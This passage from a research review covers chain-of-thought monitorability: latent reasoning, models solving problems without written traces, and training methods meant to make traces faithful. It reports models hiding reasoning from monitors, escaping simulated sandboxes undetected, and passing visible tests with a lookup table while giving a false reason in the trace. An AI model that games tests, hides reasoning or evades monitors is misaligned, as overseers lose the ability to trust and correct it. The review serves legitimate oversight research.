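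Rare content is even harder to track. Suppose that one in every 1,000 affected traces contains a kind of statement that the grader marks down. Those traces make up 1.5% × 0.1%, or 0.0015%, of the training responses. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A very large run could still contain enough of them to teach the model to leave out such statements, and a general monitorability score might not change.

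Differences in set-up also help explain why OpenAI's result differs from that of Baker and colleagues, who directly penalized signs of cheating in the trace. OpenAI's graders had access to the traces, but there is little sign that the traces affected their scores, and only a small share of the training was affected. OpenAI also measured the effect with a broad score, which is less likely to detect a change confined to one topic. Its result is good evidence that brief, weak exposure does not cause a large general loss of monitorability, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a particular kind of reasoning is strongly penalized.

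Even if developers never graded reasoning traces, training would still put some pressure on them. Redwood Research's reviewer notes that rewarding the style of final outputs can change the traces too, and that developers sometimes fine-tune new models on the outputs of old ones, which could pass on any damage. Either effect might be larger than that of a small amount of accidental grading.

### Reasoning without text

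In latent reasoning, a model reasons without writing out the steps. In a method called Coconut, the model feeds its latest internal state, a long list of numbers, back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. This saves tokens but leaves no written trace to check. Researchers can still ask whether the answer depends on the reasoning that the problem requires.

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tracked this dependence during training. They trained GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on a set of logic questions called ProsQA. Each question gives linked statements such as "every wug is a dax" and asks which of two conclusions follows. The model has to find a chain of statements that leads to one of the conclusions.

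For 405 of 500 test questions, the researchers could change a single link so that the other conclusion became correct, and a search program confirmed each new answer. Their measure of responsiveness is

responsiveness = (share correct on both versions) / (share correct on the original).

Coconut starts training with written reasoning steps and replaces one more step with a latent state every five epochs (passes through the training data), up to a maximum of six. The table covers epochs 11 to 20, when the number of latent states rose from two to three. The third row follows from the others.

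| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original question | 72.8% | 90.6% |
| Correct on the edited question | 60.7% | 27.9% |
| Correct on both | 50.6% | 25.6% |
| Responsiveness | 69.5% | 28.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary questions alone would have shown steady improvement. But the model switched to the new answer only 28.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two conclusions, so it tended to keep its old answer even after the edit removed the path to it. It was probably using some other feature of the question that the edit left in place.

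At epoch 48, the model was right on 96.8% of questions after edits that preserved the answer and on 20.9% after edits that changed it, so editing did not simply confuse the model. The fall in responsiveness also appeared in two more training runs and in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

Jin and colleagues compared the best checkpoint of each training method, chosen by validation accuracy. The model that wrote out its steps had a responsiveness of 72.5%, and the one that answered immediately had 0.3%. Coconut had the highest accuracy of the four methods, but its responsiveness was 16.6%, closer to that of the model that answered immediately. CODI, which uses six latent states from the start of training, scored 3.8% and had never been much more responsive. Unlike CODI, Coconut had been responsive earlier in training, which comparing only the final models would have missed.

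They also replaced all the latent states with random noise to see whether the answer changed. On ProsQA, it changed less often as training went on, which suggests that the model was relying less on those states. However, noise lost much of its effect whether or not the model kept following the edit. Between epochs 15 and 48, the median drop in the model's preference for its answer shrank from 1.71 to 0.20 on questions where it stopped following the edit, and from 1.93 to 0.13 on questions where it still followed the edit. The model could therefore respond correctly to a changed path while hardly depending on its latent states.

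The trend also depended on the form of the question. Jin and colleagues trained separate Coconut models on two versions of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, one offering a choice between the correct answer and a wrong one, and the other asking for the number. As training progressed, replacing the latent states changed fewer answers on the two-option version, as on ProsQA, but more on the open version. Coconut performed better than a model that reasoned in written steps on the two-option version and worse on the open one.

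A plausible explanation is that two options let the model pick the likelier-looking answer without calculating. An open question about 17 × 24 offers no options, so the model depends more on the intermediate results. The format also affects the size of the scores, because a model guessing between two options would still repeat its original answer about half the time. That cannot explain why the two trends ran in opposite directions.

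To test whether removing the written steps caused the loss of responsiveness on ProsQA, the researchers delayed the point at which the reasoning became fully latent, and the loss also came later. They then kept some supervision of the removed steps by training each latent position directly on the step it replaced, which raised responsiveness in the later stages. Answer accuracy had not been enough to preserve the reasoning, and outcome rewards have the same weakness with written traces.

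### Scale, architecture and data

A model can also come to need less text by getting better at working without it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports work by a team at OpenAI on two relevant properties: how well a model solves problems without a trace, and controllability, which is how well it can follow instructions about what its trace contains.

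The team found that ability without a trace improved as perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Lowering this number is the basic aim of pretraining, so the result implies that ordinary progress makes written reasoning less necessary. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds a strong correlation and urges all the leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their models.

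Some architecture changes also improved what models could do without a reasoning trace, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. The reinforcement learning finding reverses OpenAI's March 2026 report that controllability fell with post-training. The effect may depend on which tasks the training rewards.

Pachocki's summary calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, and they are even less direct as measures of faithfulness. A model that can work out 17 × 24 without writing the steps may still write them and use them, so having this ability doesn't show that the model ignored its written steps.

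Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability by how long people take to do the same tasks. It tests 14 models on 43 benchmarks and estimates how long people need for the questions that a model answers correctly half the time without a trace. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes, and the time for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

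GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, appears to have broken from that trend. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported at the time that the model performed better than earlier ones but was harder to monitor. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports that monitorability decreased on its standard tests, and warns that similar decreases in future models would soon leave the company much less confident in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

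OpenAI attributes the decrease to greater capability, not to direct training pressure on the traces or to the architecture. Astra does use a small amount of recurrent depth, meaning it runs some layers repeatedly for each token. This relaxes the limit on computation per token that makes written steps useful, so it should help a model work without a trace. OpenAI considers the effect on monitorability minimal so far, but comparing Astra with its predecessor cannot test that claim because the two models also differ in capability.

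The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) accompanies *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). The report concludes that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, reports that Astra solved mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, and that no earlier model AISI tested had got beyond problems that take such a student about 6 minutes. That increase is 2.7 doublings, which would take nearly three years at the rate Redwood Research found, although the two groups used different questions. In September, AISI had put Astra's figure at about 30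 minutes and cautioned that the model might have seen some of the test problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

Controllability rose as well. In OpenAI's system card, Astra followed instructions about its trace in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. This comparison doesn't control for problem difficulty, since a model that reasons more briefly will reach 1,000 tokens only on harder problems. AISI found a similar rise across recent models, but the models still struggled to follow such instructions in traces tens of thousands of words long. AISI's tests told the models explicitly what to leave out, so they measure how well models can omit things on request, not how often traces omit things in ordinary use.

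Another AISI result concerns monitors that never read the trace. According to 凤凰网, in the least protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The result shows that monitoring actions alone has become less reliable, which makes the information in traces more valuable, but it does not show whether those traces are faithful.

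OpenAI's tests of Astra give some evidence that traces remain informative when a model needs them. The researchers gave Astra mathematical problems unrelated to its main task, which it had to solve without alerting a monitor. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both the trace and the actions, and knew to look for irrelevant mathematics, detected the work every time. METR had found much the same with clues too complex for a model to use without writing out its reasoning. As models get better at solving problems without a trace, fewer problems will require one.

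## Training methods that aim at faithful or grounded reasoning

If models increasingly don't need written reasoning, developers may still want to train them to use it. They can show a model better examples, reward some property of the trace, or change what the training update can strengthen. Researchers have tried all three and mostly report success, though often on the same measure they trained for.

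### When the reward is also the test

Training a model on a faithfulness score reinforces whatever raises the score, and the easiest way to raise it may have little to do with faithfulness. After such training, a high score is no longer independent evidence that the model's reasoning is faithful.

In a control experiment, Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B for citing a hint that had changed its answer. Across four sets of reasoning questions, it cited the hint in 78% of such cases, up from 66%. But its accuracy fell from 51% to 46%, and the rest of its reasoning came to matter less to its answers, which became less sensitive both to cutting the trace short and to inserting mistakes.

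Mendi and Bent found a related problem in *Why2Speak*, their study of group conversations. When they rewarded the model for depending on its trace, it learned to depend on the presence of text, regardless of the content. Results also varied more between random seeds (runs that differ only by chance) than between training objectives, so a ranking based on one run of each objective could have been due to luck.

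A test of a training method needs a measure that the training did not reward, preferably one that could have worsened while the rewarded measure improved. Sun and colleagues found that training on one measure usually raised others but sometimes lowered them. The test also needs several random seeds and a control for the trace's content, such as replacing the trace with neutral text of the same length. It should compare accuracy with that of ordinary training using the same resources, including extra examples, judge models and training steps. Otherwise, a method may seem to preserve accuracy only because it used more resources.

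### Examples before reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues suspected that outcome rewards had failed on some tasks because the model almost never wrote a useful trace for the reward to reinforce. They used a stronger model, o3-mini, to generate worked solutions for eight tasks where CIR and SR had ended near zero, mostly grid, logic and bit-counting puzzles. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate these traces before starting RLVR. They did not train on the final answers during the imitation stage, so that the model would learn a way of reasoning instead of the answers.

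| Expert traces | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without expert traces and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces. Even two examples kept SR from collapsing, which supports the suspicion about what the model was failing to write.

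SR is a less independent measure than CIR here, because o3-mini was prompted to write reasoning that a verifier could follow to the same answer, which is close to the definition of SR. The training examples therefore had that property by design. The rise in CIR is better evidence, since the prompt didn't request reasoning that the model's own answer would depend on, but it doesn't show whether the content of the steps matters or only their presence. The accuracy comparison is also uneven, because only one group of models was trained on worked solutions from a stronger model. A fairer baseline would have been trained on o3-mini's answers without its reasoning.

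### Rewarding traces that affect the answer

Expert traces may not be available, so Yu and colleagues also tried adding one of their measures to the outcome reward:

reward = outcome + α × SR, or reward = outcome + β × CIR.

To save computation, they estimated CIR by cutting each trace at ten points instead of after every token. With α or β set to 1, the rewarded measure rose and final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, which is the best evidence that the traces improved. The stricter SR−, which deletes restatements of the question, also rose, so the model was not just copying the question into its trace.

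Three further seeds with a CIR reward also ended near the baseline's accuracy, though they learned more slowly at first. The researchers did not repeat the SR runs because the verifier was a commercial model and each run was expensive. They sampled four responses per prompt in those runs instead of the usual eight.

Both rewards create awkward incentives. Suppose one response to 17 × 24 gives a vague plan and answers 408, while another writes out 340 + 78 and answers 418. With α = 1, the first gets 1 for its answer and 0 for SR, and the second gets 0 for its answer and 1 for SR, so the update treats them as equally good. Under a CIR reward, checking an answer after reaching it lowers the score, so a model may learn to delay its conclusion or stop checking its work.

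#### Listeners

The REMUL reward counts matching answers from listener models. It does not depend on hints or inserted mistakes, so tests that use them are held out. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,250 questions and tested it on four other question sets. The table shows averages over those four sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Cites the hint | Early answering | Inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
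| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Both rewards together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

The listener reward improved all three faithfulness measures but lowered accuracy by 3 points. Combining it with a reward for correct answers left both accuracy and hint citation below their starting levels. REMUL therefore trains for faithfulness first, using the listener reward, and then fine-tunes the model on correct answers with no training signal on the trace. The second stage recovers the lost accuracy but reverses part of the gain on every faithfulness measure, perhaps because it teaches the model to produce the right answer without improving the reasoning before it.

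The early-answering score is calculated from the model's accuracy at each point where its reasoning is cut off, so a model could raise the score by getting worse at the questions. That cannot explain REMUL's gain, because its accuracy rose, but the gains are small. On the smallest test set, which has 120 questions, hint citation rose by 2.6 points, or about three traces at most.

When all three listeners were copies of the model in training, hint citation on that set rose by only 0.6 points, possibly because a copy can fill the same gaps in the reasoning that the original left. Training on questions from one of the test benchmarks raised accuracy on that benchmark to 83%, but hint citation fell below its starting level.

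#### Predicting other answers

Hase and Potts (2026) use simulatability as a reward in counterfactual simulation training. As Jia and colleagues describe it, the method rewards a trace that helps a simulator predict what the model would do with a changed input. This reward favours a trace that admits the model copied the professor's answer, because a trace that showed a multiplication instead would mislead the simulator. A listener reward may be just as high for a trace that hides the copying.

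The model could also earn such a reward by becoming easier to predict, such as by giving the same answer whatever the input. A test of the method should compare predictions with and without the trace, as NSG does, and check that accuracy has not fallen. It should also use kinds of changes that did not appear in training, since a model that has learned to mention professors may still fail to mention an answer key in the metadata.

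#### Information shared with the answer

A more general approach is to make the trace as informative about the output as possible. Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do this by maximising the mutual information between the two. For a trace C and an answer A, this is

I(C;A) = H(A) − H(A|C),

the uncertainty about the answer that disappears once someone knows the trace.

Suppose a model answers 408 in half its runs and 418 in the other half, so the entropy of its answer, H(A), is 1 bit. If every trace contains only "I will multiply carefully", the trace doesn't help predict the answer, and the mutual information I(C;A) is 0. If the traces that end in 408 contain 340 + 68 and the others contain 340 + 78, the trace is enough to predict the answer, and I(C;A) is 1 bit. Measuring I(C;A) doesn't require labels for which traces are faithful or which answer is right.

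High mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring an answer through its trace. A private code that uses one stock phrase for 408 and another for 418 would still score 1 bit. A trace can also leave out the professor's role and have high mutual information, because a false 78 predicts 418 perfectly.

Anwar and Bakker tested the objective on three "model organisms", which are models built to exhibit a problem. In this case, their traces had become less useful to a monitor. The objective recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. It also improved monitorability in models without this problem, and made their unsafe behaviour easier to predict, both for monitors that read the trace and for probes that read the model's activations.

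Those predictions are a good held-out test because unsafe behaviour is not part of the objective. The probe results also suggest that more than the wording changed, although activations partly encode the words a model has written. Faithfulness improved along with monitorability, but this correlation doesn't show that every gain in monitorability made the trace a better account of the model's reasoning. Anwar and Bakker propose a separate training stage for monitorability, in addition to the current practice of shielding traces from direct pressure.

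### Rewarding support from evidence

Other methods aim at grounding. *FaithRL* addresses the two kinds of misplaced credit that Gui and colleagues identified in outcome rewards: lucky guesses and faltered reasoning. A verifier model checks whether each step draws only on the evidence that the question requires. The update then treats the steps of one response differently:

| Advantage of the response | Supported step | Unsupported step |
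|---|---|---|
| Positive | Full credit | α × the credit |
| Negative | α × the penalty | Full penalty |

The best setting was α = 0, which gives no credit to bad steps in a successful response and no penalty to good steps in a failed one. In the earlier group of eight responses to 17 × 24, a verifier that caught the arithmetic error would change the score of the false step 17 × 20 = 350 from +1 to 0. The scores of the correct lines before the copying error would change from −1 to 0.

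*FaithRL* also changes the outcome reward to discourage guessing. Let *x* be the share of questions that the model handled correctly before training, and *y* the share it answered wrongly. A correct response now earns *y*, a needless refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *x*. Qwen2.5-7B began at 59.2% and 16.3% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts. With those values, attempting an answer pays on average only if its chance of being right is above

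*x* / (*x* + *y*) = 0.592 / 0.755 = 78%.

That was the model's own success rate at the start, leaving out needless refusals.

During training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while it barely changed under ordinary GRPO. Because the update rewards supported steps, this rise mainly confirms that the training worked as designed. A fairer estimate of how much the improvement carried over is the 6.5-point gain on mathematics problems from outside the training data, where a judge compared each sentence with a reference solution.

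On three sets of questions, *FaithRL* gave Qwen about the same average correctness as GRPO (82.4% against 82.8%) and cut wrong answers from 14.4% to 7.3%, with less than 15% more computation. The new outcome reward alone cut wrong answers to 8.8%, while marking individual steps alone cut them only to 12.0% and lowered correctness by 5 points. Most of the improvement in honesty therefore came from penalizing wrong answers. The verifier checks which evidence a step uses, so a step that misreads the right document could still pass.

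#### A lighter reward for search agents

VERITAS puts much less weight on the reasoning. In the full version, Xu and colleagues use

reward = correct answer + 0.05 × information–think + 0.02 × think–answer.

The added terms reward the agent for using retrieved passages properly and for final reasoning that supports its answer. A 14-billion-parameter model, trained on 24,000 examples labelled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computes the information–think score. The agent earns reward only for correct answers during the first pass through the data, and the other terms phase in over the next half pass. Applying them from the start raised the faithfulness scores but lowered accuracy. Weights above 0.05 for these terms also hurt performance.

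A version with only the information–think term raised that score from 0.61 to 0.70, averaged over seven question sets, and accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. The same judge provided both the training reward and the evaluation score, so the agent may have partly learned to produce what the judge scores highly. Consistent with this, the score rose from 0.76 to 0.93 on Natural Questions, which supplied some of the judge's training examples, but only from 0.349 to 0.354 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which supplied none. The agent was also trained on Natural Questions, so familiarity with that dataset could also explain the larger gain there.

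Among the measures that training did not reward, think–answer support rose from 0.81 to 0.87, while the score for well-motivated searches stayed at about 0.84. The rise in think–answer support is the better evidence of improvement, though it is measured by matching words. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, so repeated runs would be needed to trust that gain.

#### Minimum standards for reasoning about images

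Training vision-language models with accuracy rewards alone can make their answers less consistent with their reasoning. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on spatial questions with a reward for correct answers and formatting. Over 1,000 steps, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose answer contradicted the reasoning rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one case, the reasoning supported "lamp" but the model answered "box".

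Their alternative maximises the same reward subject to minimum average scores for three properties:

- consistency of at least 0.95, where a judge model checks that the answer follows from the trace
- semantic grounding of at least 0.95, where the judge checks each claim about the picture
- spatial grounding of at least 0.7, which compares boxes in the trace with the correct regions of the image.

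Each property has a weight λ that starts at 1 and changes after every batch:

λ ← λ + 0.05 × (minimum − average score), kept between 0 and 5.

The weight on consistency rises by 0.01 if consistency averages 0.75 and falls by 0.002 if it averages 0.99. The algorithm computes a separate advantage for each score, multiplies it by that score's weight, λ, and adds the result to the task advantage. Normalising the scores separately prevents one that varies widely from dominating the others. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that it also helps when a score is identical across a group, but that score's advantage is zero either way.

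Only responses with correct answers count toward the first two properties. Otherwise, the model could meet the standards by giving wrong answers with coherent, well-described reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Answer contradicts the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and spatial grounding added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Faithful GRPO, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
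| Faithful GRPO, adaptive weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

The paper's abstract reports the drop as from 24.5% to 1.7%, but its results give 26.1% as the starting figure. Adding scores to the reward removed most of the contradictions. The constrained versions removed most of the rest and improved accuracy, though the adaptive weights contributed less than a point. The share of visual claims that were true rose from 72.7% to 86.0%, but was still only 60.1% on the hardest benchmark.

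The researchers trained with one judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, and evaluated with another, GPT-5.4, which guards against a model that exploits one judge's quirks. But both judges applied the same definitions, and neither definition tests whether the answer depended on the trace. If a derivation ends in 340 + 78 = 418 and the model answers 418, the two are consistent even if the model copied the number from the professor. The results are strong evidence of fewer contradictions and better descriptions, but weak evidence of faithfulness.

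*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* reports that faithfulness also fell in its models when they were rewarded for accuracy, but that training could collapse onto shortcuts when they were rewarded for faithfulness. One possible shortcut is to make few checkable claims. A trace containing only "the answer is B" cannot contradict the answer B, and a trace with a single safe remark about the picture can get full marks for grounding. Researchers who use these rewards should count the checkable claims in each trace before and after training.

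### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues keep the usual reward for correct answers or passed tests, so the model has no faithfulness judge to exploit. They change only how the model learns from its responses, using four methods intended to favour the route from prompt to trace to answer over the direct route from prompt to answer.

The update mask blocks attention from the answer to the prompt while the training algorithm recomputes the response's probabilities. The model can then make a successful answer more likely mainly by extracting more information from the trace. But the model could attend to the prompt when it generated the answer, so the update works on a different computation from the one that produced the answer. The gradient mask avoids this mismatch by leaving the computation unchanged and blocking only the gradients that would pass through those attention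 links.

CoT-only gradients limit which tokens can directly change the weights. A standard layer multiplies its input X by weights W and adds b. The modified layer computes

Y = (X ⊙ *m*)W + (X ⊙ (1 − *m*)) sg(W) + b,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, *m* is 1 for trace tokens and 0 for all others, and sg treats the weights as fixed. The output is exactly the same, but the weights now learn only from what happens at the trace tokens. A wrong answer of 418 can still change how the model processes 17 × 4 = 78, because the learning signal travels back from the answer to the trace. It cannot directly teach the model, at the answer itself, to fetch 418 from the prompt.

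FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) makes the prompt less dependable. It shifts the model's internal representation of the prompt by

δ = ε × sign(∇L),

where L is the training loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to that representation, and ε sets the size of the shift. This moves every number in the representation in the direction that increases the loss. The algorithm then computes the update with the shift in place, which should favour answers that draw on the trace.

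Both masks share KL-DE's blind spot, because the professor's guess can still reach the answer through the model's internal states at the trace tokens.

#### Arithmetic with a professor's guess

The first experiment trained Gemma 3 1B on the arithmetic task with the professor's guess. Under ordinary training, accuracy levelled off near 75%, the share of guesses that were right. The model increasingly copied wrong guesses, but its traces rarely contained the guess. All four methods substantially raised the share of traces that did. CoT-only gradients also gave much higher accuracy on problems where the guess was wrong, so the model was copying fewer wrong guesses.

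The disclosure measure is very lenient because it counts any trace that contains the guessed number. The derivation that ends in 340 + 78 = 418 would count as mentioning the professor's guess of 418. A model could improve its score just by writing its final answer in the trace.

Changing the guess in either the prompt or the trace is a more informative test. Under ordinary training, the prompt's influence increasingly outweighed the trace's. Under CoT-only gradients and both masks, the trace mattered about as much as the prompt or more, while FACT's gains were less consistent. The test partly serves as a content control because it changes a number instead of deleting text, but it does not show whether the model followed the steps in the trace or copied a conclusion from it.

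#### Code repair

In the second experiment, Gemma 3 4B trained on the code-repair task, where only the visible tests earn a reward. With every method, it soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. It increasingly passed the visible tests by writing a lookup table of their cases. After ordinary training, its reasoning traces almost never showed the table. The gradient mask did no better, despite its good results on arithmetic. With CoT-only gradients, the update mask and FACT, the table appeared in the traces much more often. The pattern was similar in a 12-billion-parameter model.

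These methods did not stop the cheating, and the traces described it misleadingly. In the published examples, the model first writes that the code fails on empty input or certain dimensions, then introduces a "corrected version" that is actually the lookup table. The stated reason for the change is false, but a monitor would catch the cheating from the code in the trace. The same table also appears in the answer, so a monitor could catch it by reading only the submitted program.

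#### Hints that training never included

The third experiment is the best test of the approach. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DAPO-Math, a set of mathematics problems, without hints, and then added wrong hints to 1,000 held-out problems. They compared CoT-only gradients with ordinary training and left out the masks, which required too much computation at this scale.

The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often, but they differed in how often their traces revealed the hints they followed. Under ordinary training, this rate fell as training went on, both by the lenient measure and by one that required explicit acknowledgement. With CoT-only gradients, the rate of explicit acknowledgement held steady and the lenient measure levelled off at about 90%.

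This result meets more of the standard than most. The model never trained on hints, disclosure was not part of the reward, and accuracy did not fall. The method prevented a decline in explicit acknowledgement but did not make the model more open than it had been. Gradient measures also indicated that answers came to depend more on the trace, but those measures are sensitive to trace length, and the experiment had no filler control. Jia and colleagues report no repeated runs for any of the three experiments. If results vary across seeds as much here as they did for Mendi and Bent, one run of each method is too few to attribute the difference to CoT-only gradients.
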